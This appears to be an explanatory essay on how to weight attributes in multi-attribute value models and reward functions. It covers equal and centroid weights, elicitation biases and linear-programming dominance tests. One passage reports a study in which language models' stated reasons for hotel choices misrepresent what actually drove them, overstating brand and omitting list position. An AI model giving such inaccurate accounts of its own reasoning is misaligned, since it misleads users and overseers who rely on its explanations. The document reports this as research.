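*Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* (Newman, 1976) uses an equivalent formula from a 1964 textbook. For weights in the ratio 3:2:1, q is 7/18, so the correlation is √(6/7), or 0.93, if the attributes are uncorrelated. If the scores are also normally distributed, we can convert the correlation into the share of pairs that the two sums rank the same way, which would be 50% for guessing.

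| Correlation between attributes | Correlation of sums, true weights 3 : 2 : 1 | Pairs ranked the same way | Correlation of sums if only one attribute matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 94% | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 88% | 0.58 |
| −0.25 | 0.84 | 82% | 0.41 |
| −0.4 | 0.68 | 74% | 0.26 |

When attributes are positively correlated, an outcome that is good on one is usually good on the others, so any positive weights will rank it near the top. If the correlations are negative, gains on some attributes mostly cancel losses on others, and the equally weighted sum hardly varies. At a correlation of −0.5, the lower limit, the sum is constant and can't rank the outcomes.

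The last column is the worst case, since q can't exceed 1. Einhorn and Hogarth derived this lower bound. When attributes are uncorrelated, the bound falls as more are added, but real weights are rarely as extreme as the worst case requires. Newman calculated the correlation when the true weights are k, k − 1 and so on down to 1, and found that it stays near 0.9 even with ten uncorrelated attributes.

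### Equal weights among undominated options

A dominated option never has the highest total, so the weights matter most for ranking the undominated options, which can differ greatly from options in general.

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, objected to equal weights mainly because attributes are negatively correlated among the options that are hard to choose between. Test scores and grades are positively correlated among all applicants to a graduate program, but applicants who are strong on both are easy to decide on, and the hard cases are strong on one and weak on the other. With only two attributes, moving from one undominated option to another always raises one score and lowers the other, so the rank correlation is −1. The ordinary correlation depends on the shape of the trade-off curve, and it lay between −1 and −0.73 for the curves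 McClelland considered typical. At −0.93, with true weights of 3 : 1, equal weights account for only 12% of the variance in true value.

With k attributes, the average correlation can't fall below −1/(k − 1), so the more attributes there are, the less strongly pairs can be opposed on average. In McClelland's simulations, however, the average correlation among undominated options came close to this limit. In a real case, a Massachusetts school board had to choose between six ways of dividing a fixed budget among four subjects. The average correlation was −0.33, the limit for four attributes. Equal weights on dollars would have given all six budgets the same score, because each spent the same total.

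A designer could therefore test equal weights on a random sample of trips, find that they agree well with careful judgments, and still get poor results from a trained agent. With only a few attributes, most trips in the sample would be dominated, while training would push the agent towards undominated ones.

Two rankings can correlate poorly and still have the same winner, so McClelland also measured the share of the maximum value that equal weights achieve. Suppose the undominated options form a quarter circle, so that the squares of the two scores add up to 1, and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The best option scores (0.95, 0.32) and is worth 0.79. Equal weights select (0.71, 0.71), which is worth 0.71, or 90% of the maximum. Reversing the true weights would select (0.32, 0.95), worth 60% of the maximum.

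The loss depends heavily on the shape of the trade-off. If one option is nearly best on both attributes, choosing by equal weights selects it and always achieves at least 92% of the maximum. If the trade-off is almost a straight line, equal weights can lose up to 47%.

Newman had already found an example among real cars. The Automobile Club of Southern California rated 24 cars on 11 attributes, and fuel economy was negatively correlated with acceleration, quietness and crashworthiness. The club's weights put a Volvo first with 68 points and a BMW in a tie for eighth with 59. Equal weights put the BMW first, but only narrowly, with 8.7 points to the Volvo's 8.6. The two rankings agreed fairly well overall, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

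### The bullets in Denver

Both sides of the debate used the case of the Denver police, who in the 1970s wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker. Opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate 80 bullets on stopping effectiveness and severity of injury. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones. The city council and the other parties accepted the resulting bullet. Dawes counts this as a success for improper sums.

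The new bullet stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure, so it dominated the old bullet and was an improvement under any weights. But seven other bullets were also undominated, and the choice among the eight did depend on the weights. McClelland points out that only three of them could ever win under a weighted sum. For each of the others, a mixture of two winners would be better on both attributes, so no weights put it first. With scores for stopping power and for avoiding injury, each from 0 to 1, the three were:

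| Scores | Weight on stopping power for which it wins |
| --- | --- |
| (0, 1) | Below 0.33 |
| (0.28, 0.86) | 0.33 to 0.54 |
| (1, 0) | Above 0.54 |

Equal weights select the middle bullet. Someone whose true weight on stopping power was 0.7 would get a value of 0.45 from it instead of 0.7 from their preferred bullet, a loss of more than a third. Equal weights gave the parties a compromise they could accept, but this doesn't show that it was close to what each of them wanted.

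Dawes accepted that the results for equal weights hold when attributes are not negatively correlated, but defended correlation as a measure of success. A graduate program with many places has to find the best group of applicants, so the whole ranking matters, not only the top applicant. McClelland accepted the results for prediction but disputed their use for choosing among options. Stillwell and Edwards, using data from three decisions, also found that removing dominated options makes the result more sensitive to the weights. For reward design, the critics' argument is stronger because training searches for a single high-scoring policy.

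Most of the large losses the critics found came from getting the order of the weights wrong, which suggests using stand-in weights that follow the correct order. In the quarter-circle example, where the lighter attribute's true weight is 0.25, any estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 gives at least 95% of the maximum. In the bullet case, weights of ⅔ and ⅓ in the right order give at least 88%. For the cars, weights of 11, 10, 9 and so on, assigned by rank, select the same Volvo as the club's weights.

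### Weights from a ranking

If the designer has ranked the attributes, the centre of the weight region is a natural stand-in. With three attributes, averaging the region's corners, (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), gives the *rank-order centroid* weights:

w₁ = (1 + ½ + ⅓)/3 = 0.611, w₂ = (½ + ⅓)/3 = 0.278, w₃ = (⅓)/3 = 0.111.

In general, with n attributes listed from heaviest to lightest,

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n).

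A trip's value changes in proportion to the weights, so its value at the centroid equals its average value over the region. Choosing by centroid weights therefore gives the highest expected value if every set of weights that fits the ranking is equally likely.

Using centroid weights is a strong assumption when there are many attributes, because a designer who only ranks the attributes doesn't specify how much more the first matters than the last. The ratio of the heaviest centroid weight to the lightest is 5.5 with three attributes, 11 with five and 29 with ten.

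Centroid weights perform well in simulations. In *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information*, Sarabando and Dias report that Barron and Barrett compared them with equal weights and other formulas in 1996 and found that they gave the best approximation. Sarabando and Dias ran their own simulations with 5, 10 or 15 attributes and 5, 10 or 15 options, using 5,000 random problems for each combination. They drew true weights and scores at random, found the best option, and checked whether centroid weights selected it from the ranking alone. Centroid weights selected the best option in 80% to 88% of problems and placed it in the top two at least 94% of the time. The average loss was between 0.02 and 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the largest loss in any problem was 0.42.

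Sarabando and Dias also tested cases where people can only rank the options on each attribute, without scoring them. By spacing the scores evenly in rank order and using centroid weights, they found the best option in 71% to 76% of problems. If people also ranked the gaps between neighbouring options, and the centroid formula set the gap sizes, this rose to 79% to 84%, almost as good as knowing the scores.

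These tests favour the centroid because it is the average of the region over which the simulated weights were evenly spread. Another formula could do better if designers' real weights are usually closer to equal, or more extreme. The tests also assumed that designers rank their attributes without mistakes. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* adds random errors to the judgments, and reports conditions in which asking for numerical ratios between weights leads to better decisions than asking for a ranking.

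Centroid weights are still in use. *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information* (Wang, 2024) extends a method that includes them and applies it to choosing emergency suppliers during a rainstorm disaster in Zhengzhou.

### When the stand-ins agree

For the delivery vehicle, centroid weights give A 8.4, D 7.0, B 6.3 and C 5.9. Equal weights give the same order, but this agreement doesn't confirm it. Every set of weights in the region puts A first and D above B, so only C's position depends on which weights are chosen. Equal weights and the centroid agree on C's position, but they are only two points in the region, one at a corner and the other in the middle.

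The rest of the region doesn't always agree with them. If we spread the weights evenly over it, three orders are possible:

| Order | Share of the weight region | Example of weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, D, B, C | 75% | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 |
| A, D, C, B | 14% | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 |
| A, C, D, B | 11% | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 |

Both stand-ins therefore rank C wrongly for a designer who cares about speed almost as much as safety, and little about cost. Asking the designer whether B is better than C is more reliable than trying a third formula. If the designer says yes, C must also rank below D, and the order A, D, B, C follows without any assumed weights.

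## Asking people for weights

Asking the designer for the weights avoids having to assume them. A weight compares a change in one attribute with a change in another, so the designer has to know how large both changes are. Without those sizes, the question "How important is safety?" has no definite answer.

### Why importance depends on the range

Suppose the designer's weights per point are 3 for safety, 2 for speed and 1 for cheapness. Across the four trips, safety runs from 5 to 9, speed from 4 to 9 and cheapness from 3 to 9. Going from worst to best is therefore worth 3 × 4 = 12 on safety, 2 × 5 = 10 on speed and 1 × 6 = 6 on cheapness, so safety matters most in choosing among the trips. If better brakes brought every trip's safety score to between 8 and 9, going from worst to best on safety would be worth only 3, and safety would matter least, even though the designer would still give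 up three points of cheapness for one of safety.

Analysts often stretch each scale so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 10. If a 5 on safety becomes 0 and a 9 becomes 10, each old point turns into 2.5 new ones, and the weight has to fall from 3 to 1.2. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the general rule for attributes whose value rises in a straight line. If a range r now fills the scale that used to cover a range R, then

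new weight = old weight × r/R,

before rescaling the weights to add up to 1. The weight on speed falls from 2 to 1, and the weight on cheapness from 1 to 0.6. If the designer stretched the scales but kept weights of 3, 2 and 1, a point of safety on the old scale would be worth 4.5 old points of cheapness instead of 3.

### From answers to weights

The *trade-off procedure*, from Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook, calculates weights from ties between imaginary options. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, describe the steps, which look like this for the delivery vehicle:

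1. The designer fixes the ranges, here the worst and best scores among the four trips.
2. The designer ranks three trips that each have the best score on one attribute and the worst on the others. Written as (safety, speed, cheapness), they are (9, 4, 3), (5, 9, 3) and (5, 4, 9). If the first is best, safety becomes the reference attribute.
3. The designer compares (5, 9, 3), which happens to be trip C, with (s, 4, 3), and raises s from 5 until the two tie. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, they tie at s = 8⅓. The whole range of speed is therefore worth 3⅓ of the 4 points in the range of safety, or 83% of it.
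4. The designer does the same for cheapness. (5, 4, 9) ties with (7, 4, 3), so the range of cheapness is worth half the range of safety.
5. Dividing 1, 0.83 and 0.5 by their total gives weights of 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21.

With n attributes, this takes n − 1 ties. If value isn't linear in safety, the designer also has to work out the value curve for safety, because step 3 uses the value of 8⅓, not the score itself.

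The designer only says which of two trips is better or that they tie, so the procedure requires only the conditions for an additive value function, mainly mutual preferential independence. Sun and colleagues also used the ties to test independence by asking whether each tie still held with the remaining attribute at its best level.

*Swing weighting* replaces the ties with ratings. The designer imagines a trip with the worst score on everything, (5, 4, 3), and chooses which attribute to raise to its best score first. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the designer rates the other swings in comparison. One round might give:

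| Swing | Points | Weight on the swing | Points per unit of score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety, 5 to 9 | 100 | 0.43 | 25 |
| Speed, 4 to 9 | 80 | 0.35 | 16 |
| Cheapness, 3 to 9 | 50 | 0.22 | 8.3 |

Trip A has the full safety swing, four-fifths of the speed swing and half of the cheapness swing, so it gets 100 + 64 + 25 = 189 points. D gets 125, B gets 91 and C gets 80. C would have ranked above B if the designer had given speed 95 points, so the order of B and C is the one to check.

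Swing weighting requires a stronger assumption than the trade-off procedure. To say that one improvement is 80% as large as another, the designer needs a *measurable* value function, in which differences represent strength of preference. The attributes must also satisfy *difference independence*, meaning the strength of preference between two levels of one attribute doesn't depend on the levels of the others. For example, raising speed from 4 to 9 must be as large an improvement on a safe trip as on a dangerous one. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, Smith and Dyer (2021) suspect that many decision analysts don't understand the role of measurability well.

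*Direct rating* is the quickest method. The designer rates the importance of each attribute, say from 0 to 100, and divides each rating by the total to get the attribute's weight. This relies on the same independence conditions as swing weighting. The designer also has to have in mind the same attribute ranges that the scores use, but the question doesn't include those ranges.

Ward Edwards's 1977 SMART method used importance ratings of this kind, starting from the least important attribute. *SMARTS and SMARTER* (Edwards and Barron, 1994) proposed two replacements. SMARTS uses swing weights, while SMARTER needs only a ranking of the swings and assigns rank-order centroid weights. Both use an additive value function, but SMARTER doesn't require judgments about strength of preference, because a designer can rank swings just by choosing between imaginary trips, as in step 2 above.

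### Weights that barely move

If people understood weights as exchange rates, they would change them whenever the attributes' ranges changed. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights too little. They measured this with an index that is 0 if the weights don't change and 1 if they change as much as they should. According to Monat, the index was between 0.17 and 0.75, with an average of 0.34. The bias was smaller when von Nitzsch and Weber inferred the weights by regression than when they asked people for ratios directly.

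Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. Monat gives the results on the same index:

| Method | Range sensitivity (1 is correct) |
| --- | --- |
| Direct rating | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 |
| Trade-off procedure | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Fischer's explanation is that people take ranges into account to the extent that the task makes them compare changes in different attributes. The *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP) fits this explanation. People using it judge, for every pair of attributes, how many times as important one is as the other, but they compare the attributes in general, not particular changes in them. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight in the analytic hierarchy process* reports that AHP and direct ratings were both significantly less sensitive to ranges than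 swing weights and trade-offs.

People who ignore the stated range may be using one of their own. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?*, suggested that people have plausible ranges in mind and see no reason to change their weights because a few options have changed. Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron's 1991 experiments support this. In five of the six, the weights did not depend on the range. The exception used arbitrary scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, designed so that participants could not relate the scores to anything they knew.

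Monat shows how this can lead to a bad choice. A car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive car costs only $200 more than the cheapest and is better on everything else. But when every scale is stretched to run from 0 to 10, the cheapest car scores 7.0 and the most expensive 3.0. If the buyer adjusts the weights fully for the ranges, the most expensive car scores 8.2 and the cheapest 1.8. At a range sensitivity of 0.62, the figure for swing weighting, the cheapest car still scores higher, by 5.1 to 4.9.

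Monat's remedy is to fix the scales rather than change the weights. The buyer chooses a price that deserves a 10 and one that deserves a 0, such as $4,000 and $6,000 for a television. Prices of $5,050 and $5,200 then score 4.75 and 4 instead of 10 and 0. A fixed scale also suits reward design, because the range of trips changes as an agent learns. However, it gives the right weights only if people have their chosen range in mind when they judge importance. Von Nitzsch and Weber tested weights based on an intuitive range and found them no better than weights from other ranges. A safer approach is to fix the scales and also ask about specific changes on them, such as whether raising safety from 5 to 9 is worth more than raising speed from 4 to 9.

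### Splitting an attribute

The designer could replace safety with two attributes, injuries and property damage. If they cover the same consequences as safety did, their weights should add up to the old weight on safety. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found that people give an objective more total weight when it is divided into more attributes.

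This may happen because people start from equal weights and adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* bases a correction method on this explanation. Suppose the designer's true weight on safety is 0.43, but the stated weight is always halfway between the true weight and an equal share. With three attributes, an equal share is 0.33, so the designer states (0.43 + 0.33)/2 = 0.38. After safety is split into two attributes, their combined equal share is 0.50, so their stated total is about 0.46.

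An analyst can calculate the designer's true weight from the two answers. The equal share rose by 0.17 and the stated weight by 0.08, about half as much, so the designer moves only halfway from equal weights to the true weight. The true weight is 2 × 0.38 − 0.33 = 0.43. This assumes the designer adjusts by the same fraction each time.

Another explanation for the splitting bias is that people's numbers mostly express a ranking. Someone might give 100, 80 and 60 to any three attributes in order of importance, then add a fourth number when one attribute is split in two. Dividing each number by the total then gives the two parts more weight together than the original attribute had. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* attributes the bias to this combination of ranking and dividing by the total. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* uses the same habit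 to explain why different methods give the same person different weights, since each method leads people to use a different set of numbers.

The size of an individual's bias is hard to judge from group data. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that averages over many people tend towards equal weights and don't describe what any one person does. A designer can check for the bias by stating weights before and after a split and comparing the totals.

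### When the procedures disagree

Fischer found that trade-offs gave the most important attribute more weight than swing weighting or direct ratings did. Sun and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Rezaei in which the correct weights were known, and both SMART and swing weighting underweighted the more important attributes and overweighted the less important ones. So the same preferences may produce more equal weights when people give ratings than when they make trade-offs.

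The trade-off procedure can also give inconsistent weights. Sun and colleagues asked people to compare apartments by rent (€600 to €1,500 a month), distance to work (5 to 15 km) and distance to the shops (100 to 500 m). One participant judged that cutting the commute from 15 to 5 km was worth the same as cutting the rent from €1,500 to €1,000, which this participant valued at 42% of a cut across the whole rent range. Moving from 500 to 100 m from the shops was worth a rent cut from €1,500 to €1,200, or 25% of the value of the full cut. These answers imply that the commute matters 1.67 times as much as the distance to the shops, but when the participant compared the two directly, the answer implied that it mattered twice as much.

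Sun and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to *anchoring*. People raise an attribute from its worst level and stop too soon, which makes that attribute seem more valuable than it is. When the most important attribute is the reference, people raise the reference itself, but when the least important one is the reference, they raise the attribute they are comparing with it. If anchoring is the cause, the two sets of ties should therefore give different weights. Among 336 participants, the average weights were:

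| Attribute, by the participant's own ranking | Most important as reference | Least important as reference | Both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most important | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Middle | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Least important | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The average differences are small, but one participant's weight on the middle attribute changed by 0.66. When Sun and colleagues used the weights to rank sets of five undominated apartments, the rankings from the two references had an average Kendall correlation of 0.69, which means they agreed on about 85% of pairs.

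The proposed remedy, the *best-worst trade-off* method, collects both sets of ties and finds the weights that come closest to fitting them all. These combined weights, shown in the last column, mostly fall between the other two sets, which Sun and colleagues count as a success. But a compromise between two sets of answers will usually fall between them, and nobody knows the participants' true weights, so the experiment can't show that the combined weights are more accurate. The method also needs 2n − 3 ties instead of n − 1, or 17 instead of 9 for ten attributes. Ties are already hard to give. Of 440 people recruited, 36 didn't finish, and Sun and colleagues excluded another 68 whose answers were out of range or all the same.

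### Stated importance of AI responses

Developers of AI assistants also ask people how important various attributes are. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who rated the importance of such attributes from 0 to 100 and then scored 29,347 responses from 21 language models. People rated, for example, how important it is that a model "produces factual and informative responses", without being told how much more or less factual the responses might be.

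The average ratings were 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factuality, 87 for fluency, 81 for safety, 76 for diversity, 70 for creativity and 54 for reflecting the person's values. Dividing each by the total gives weights between 0.10 and 0.16, close to the 0.14 each attribute would get under equal weighting. As Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen warned, group averages make weights look more equal than they are for individuals, but 33 people gave all seven attributes the same rating.

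People who considered an attribute a priority favoured responses from models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on a text-based measure of it, possibly because the measure was poor. Requests about particular responses were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, while their general priorities didn't predict this. A designer who wants a weight for length would therefore do better to ask about length than about general priorities. Personal information of any kind improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everyone's choices together.

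### Language models as stand-ins

Some researchers now ask language models for the weights instead. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes a method for weighting the criteria used to grade AI answers, in which a model compares every pair of criteria and decides which matters more. The method uses comparisons rather than asking for numbers directly because earlier studies found models' numerical ratings inconsistent and prone to anchoring.

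Pairwise judgments can also contradict each other. If safety is twice as important as speed, and speed twice as important as price, safety should be four times as important as price. AHP measures how far a set of judgments departs from this pattern, and analysts usually reject sets that depart too far. In *CritLens* (2026), only 57.3% of the sets that a language model produced were consistent enough. People find this hard too. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) had pairs of law students, trained by an expert, weight criteria for legal questions, and had to discard 12 of the 20 sets of annotations as invalid or inconsistent. A perfectly consistent set can still be wrong if the person or model had the wrong ranges in mind.

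Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, gave small Qwen3.5 models the roles of people at a clinic. Each model rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. When the clinic description gave a later time of day and 35 to 55 more minutes of expected overtime, the rating for overtime rose by 2.5 points on average. If each minute of overtime is equally bad, the weight on overtime shouldn't depend on how much the clinic expects. The models may have treated each extra minute as worse than the last, or may have rated urgency instead of importance.

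At first, each role gave its own concern more relative weight than the other roles did in all 12 comparisons. After three rounds of exchanging scores, this clearly held in only three comparisons and was clearly reversed in six. With written arguments added, it clearly held in only one. Simply moving the scores part of the way towards the group mean preserved all 12 differences. Models that discuss their weights may therefore lose the differences that were the reason for having several roles.

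Boresta and colleagues also inferred weights from choices between ways of running an emergency department, which differed in average waiting time and in the opening hours of a minor injuries unit. They presented each pair in both orders. The 9-billion-parameter model chose the same option both times for only 19% to 26% of pairs, depending on its role, because it nearly always picked the first. It chose a dominated option in six of 30 tests, always when the better option came second. The 27-billion-parameter model passed all 30 tests, but still chose the first option 69% to 82% of the time when there was a trade-off. Passing a dominance test therefore doesn't show that a model's trade-offs are stable. Larger models may do better, and Boresta and colleagues ran these with their reasoning mode off.

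Language models can also misdescribe their own weights. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compares the reasons models gave for choosing hotels with the influence each attribute had on their choices. The two rankings of attributes agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.85. But one model mentioned the hotel's brand in up to 55% of its reasons, while brand accounted for only 2% of the influence across models. Position in the list accounted for 4%, but the models almost never mentioned it.

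The signs of the weights are easier to get right than their sizes. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), every model's choices favoured desirable attributes and lower prices, but the models also favoured one of the two options just because of its label or position. A designer probably knows the signs already and most needs help with the sizes, where a language model is least reliable.

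A designer who can't give reliable weights may still be able to say which of two outcomes is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) used 80 people's choices between AI responses as these judgments, with at most four comparisons per person. For 78 of the 80 people, at least one set of weights fitted all their choices.

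## Narrowing the set of weights with comparisons

When a designer says that one trip is better than another, that answer rules out every set of weights that would rank them the other way. After enough answers, all the remaining weights may agree on the pairs that matter, even though the designer has never stated a weight.

### Answers as half-spaces

Under a weighted sum, outcome x is at least as good as outcome y exactly when

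w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ) ≥ 0.

The scores are known, so this is a condition on the weights. If we plot each set of weights as a point, the points that meet the condition lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin and form a *half-space*. Each comparison between outcomes, each sign, and each comparison between weights gives one half-space. The weight region is the overlap of all these half-spaces.

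Ranking the three weights put trip A first and D above B, but left C unranked against both B and D. Suppose the designer now adds that a point of safety weighs at least twice as much as a point of speed, so w₁ ≥ 2w₂. Then

V(D) − V(C) = 3w₁ − 5w₂ + 6w₃ = 3(w₁ − 2w₂) + w₂ + 6w₃ > 0,

V(B) − V(C) = 2w₁ − 4w₂ + 3w₃ = 2(w₁ − 2w₂) + 3w₃ ≥ 0.

The order is therefore A, D, B, C. B is strictly better than C if cheapness has any weight at all. The values at the corners of the new region confirm the order:

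| Weights at the corner | A | D | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| ⅔, ⅓, 0 | 8.67 | 6.67 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| ½, ¼, ¼ | 8 | 7.25 | 6.25 | 5.5 |

### Three questions for a linear program

With many attributes and answers, it is easier to leave the corners to a computer. Linear programming finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints, and it can answer the three questions that Hazen (1986) treats in *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory*:

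- **Are the statements consistent?** Find the largest t for which some allowed weights put every preferred outcome ahead of its rival by at least t. If t is positive, some set of weights fits all the stated preferences.
- **Is x necessarily at least as good as y?** Find the smallest value of V(x) − V(y) in the weight region. If it is not negative, the preference is necessary.
- **Could x be the best outcome?** Find the largest t for which some weights in the region put x ahead of every other outcome by at least t. If t is zero or more, x is *potentially optimal*, meaning that it is best, or tied for best, under some allowed weights.

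If the designer above also said C is better than B, the first program would find a conflict, because V(B) − V(C) cannot be negative when w₁ ≥ 2w₂. *Dominance and potential optimality in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information* (1997) covers the other two tests for weighted sums with any linear constraints on the weights.

An outcome can pass every pairwise test and still never be best. Suppose the designer knows only the signs of the weights, and add a trip E that scores 8 on safety, 5 on speed and 7 on cheapness. None of the other trips dominates E. It beats A if w₃ > w₁ + 3w₂, and it beats D if w₂ > 2w₃. Each condition holds for some weights, but no weights satisfy both, because the first makes w₃ more than three times w₂ and the second makes it less than half of w₂.

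Averaging the scores of A and D gives (8.5, 6, 7.5), which is better than E on every attribute. E's value is therefore always below the average of A's and D's, so at least one of them always beats E. This is also why some of the Denver bullets could never win. Hazen derives a general link between dominance and potential optimality for additive functions. For weighted sums, the duality theorem of linear programming implies that an outcome is potentially optimal exactly when no mixture of the available outcomes is strictly better under all the allowed weights.

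So if the designer's favourite trip is E, no choice of weights on these three scores will make an agent prefer it to both A and D.

Curved terms can solve this problem. For example, a trip could get one point for each attribute on which it scores at least as high as E. E would get three points, and any other trip would get three only if it matched or beat E on all three attributes. The same construction works for any undominated outcome, so each one is best under some sum of increasing curves.

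### Leaving the curves open

In *Ordinal regression revisited*, Greco, Mousseau and Slowinski (2005) apply these tests without assuming that value is linear in each attribute. Their method, UTA-GMS, extends UTA, a 1982 method that fits a single value function to a person's ranking of some example outcomes. Greco and colleagues argue that picking one function is arbitrary because many usually fit. They keep every sum of increasing curves, one for each attribute, that agrees with the person's comparisons.

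A curve has infinitely many points, but only its heights at the scores that actually occur affect the comparisons. The four original trips have speed scores of 4, 5, 8 and 9, so the program needs four unknown heights for speed. It requires that:

- the heights never fall as the score rises;
- the worst level of each attribute is worth 0, and the best levels together are worth 1;
- the total for each preferred trip is higher than the total for its rival.

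The program then finds the smallest and largest possible difference between any two trips. In *Building a Set of Additive Value Functions Representing a Reference Preorder*, Figueira, Greco and Slowinski (2007) call a preference *possible* if at least one compatible function supports it and *necessary* if all of them do.

Suppose the designer knows the signs and has said only that B is better than C. With a weighted sum, this one answer settles five of the six pairs. For example, D must be better than B, because

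V(D) − V(B) = w₁ − w₂ + 3w₃ = ¼(2w₁ − 4w₂ + 3w₃) + ½w₁ + 2¼w₃,

where the expression in brackets is V(B) − V(C). Only A and D remain unranked against each other. With free curves, the same answer settles just three pairs, A over B, B over C and A over C. A designer who considers any speed below 5 unacceptable could prefer B to C and still rank D last.

Figueira and colleagues also let people compare strengths of preference, for example by saying that they prefer x to y at least as much as they prefer z to w. These comparisons can be about whole outcomes or levels of one attribute. They limit how sharply the curves can bend but, like swing weighting, require people to judge the sizes of differences.

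### Acting before the region is small

With a weighted sum, the designer who has said only that B beats C still has to choose between A and D. One cautious rule is *minimax regret*. An option's regret under given weights is the best option's value minus its own. The rule chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret across the region of possible weights.

| Corner of the region | V(A) − V(D) |
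| --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| ⅔, ⅓, 0 | 2 |
| 0, 3/7, 4/7 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −3 |

Choosing A could lose 3 points and choosing D could lose 2, so minimax regret selects D. But the worst case for A puts all the weight on cheapness, which few designers would accept. If the designer adds that safety weighs at least as much as cheapness, A can lose at most 1 point while D can still lose 2, so the rule selects A. The regrets also depend on scaling the weights to add up to 1. Another convention, such as setting the weight on safety to 1, could change the choice.

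An analyst can also discard the options that do badly throughout the region and look more closely at the rest. Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, did this for Swedish officials who had found an invasive crayfish, the marmorkrebs, in November 2012. The officials had six possible responses and didn't know whether any crayfish were left. Sahlin and colleagues put upper and lower bounds on the probabilities and on the value of each result. Several responses were bad under every combination. One of these was draining the water and adding a biocide, which the experts had judged certain to eradicate the crayfish. The officials did nothing, and nobody had reported another marmorkrebs in Sweden when the study appeared.

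### Choosing the next question

A question is most informative when each answer would remove about half of the region. After the designer says that B beats C, 52% of the remaining weights rank D above A and 48% rank A higher. Comparing A with D therefore splits the region almost evenly, and either answer completes the ranking of the four trips.

The question that splits the region most evenly isn't always the fastest way to rank particular outcomes. For the designer who has ranked the weights, asking whether safety weighs at least twice as much as speed cuts the region in half, but only a "yes" completes the order. Asking the designer to compare B and C splits the region 75 to 25, and the answer that leaves the larger part completes the order. But a reward function has to rank trajectories nobody has seen yet, which favours even splits.

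Shi and Knox build a reward-design method on this idea. They start with a box in which every weight lies between 0 and 1, so the region already reflects the known signs. If some signs are unknown, the weights can start between −1 and 1. At each step, a program finds a central point in the remaining region and creates two imaginary trips that have equal scores under the weights at that point. The new boundary passes through that point whichever trip the designer prefers.

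The number of questions is on the order of n log κ, with

κ = nR/ε,

where n is the number of attributes, R is the radius of the starting box and ε is the error the designer will tolerate in the weights. The formula is roughly what repeated halving would suggest. Narrowing the region from R to ε in each of n directions shrinks its volume by a factor of (R/ε)ⁿ, which takes n log₂(R/ε) halvings. If R is 1 and ε is 0.01, κ is 300 for three attributes and 1,000 for ten, so n log₂ κ is about 25 and 100. These are only rough guides, because the formula leaves out a constant factor. The trade-off procedure needs just nine answers for ten attributes, but they have to be exact ties.

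Shi and Knox also propose a way to drop attributes so that the designer has fewer questions to answer. Given a diagram of causes and effects, the designer can leave out an attribute if the reward already accounts for all of its causes, and an algorithm finds the set of attributes that takes the least effort to use. Dropping attributes can conflict with the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum. For example, replacing crashes with speed and icy roads would bring back the interaction between speed and ice that the crash attribute removes.

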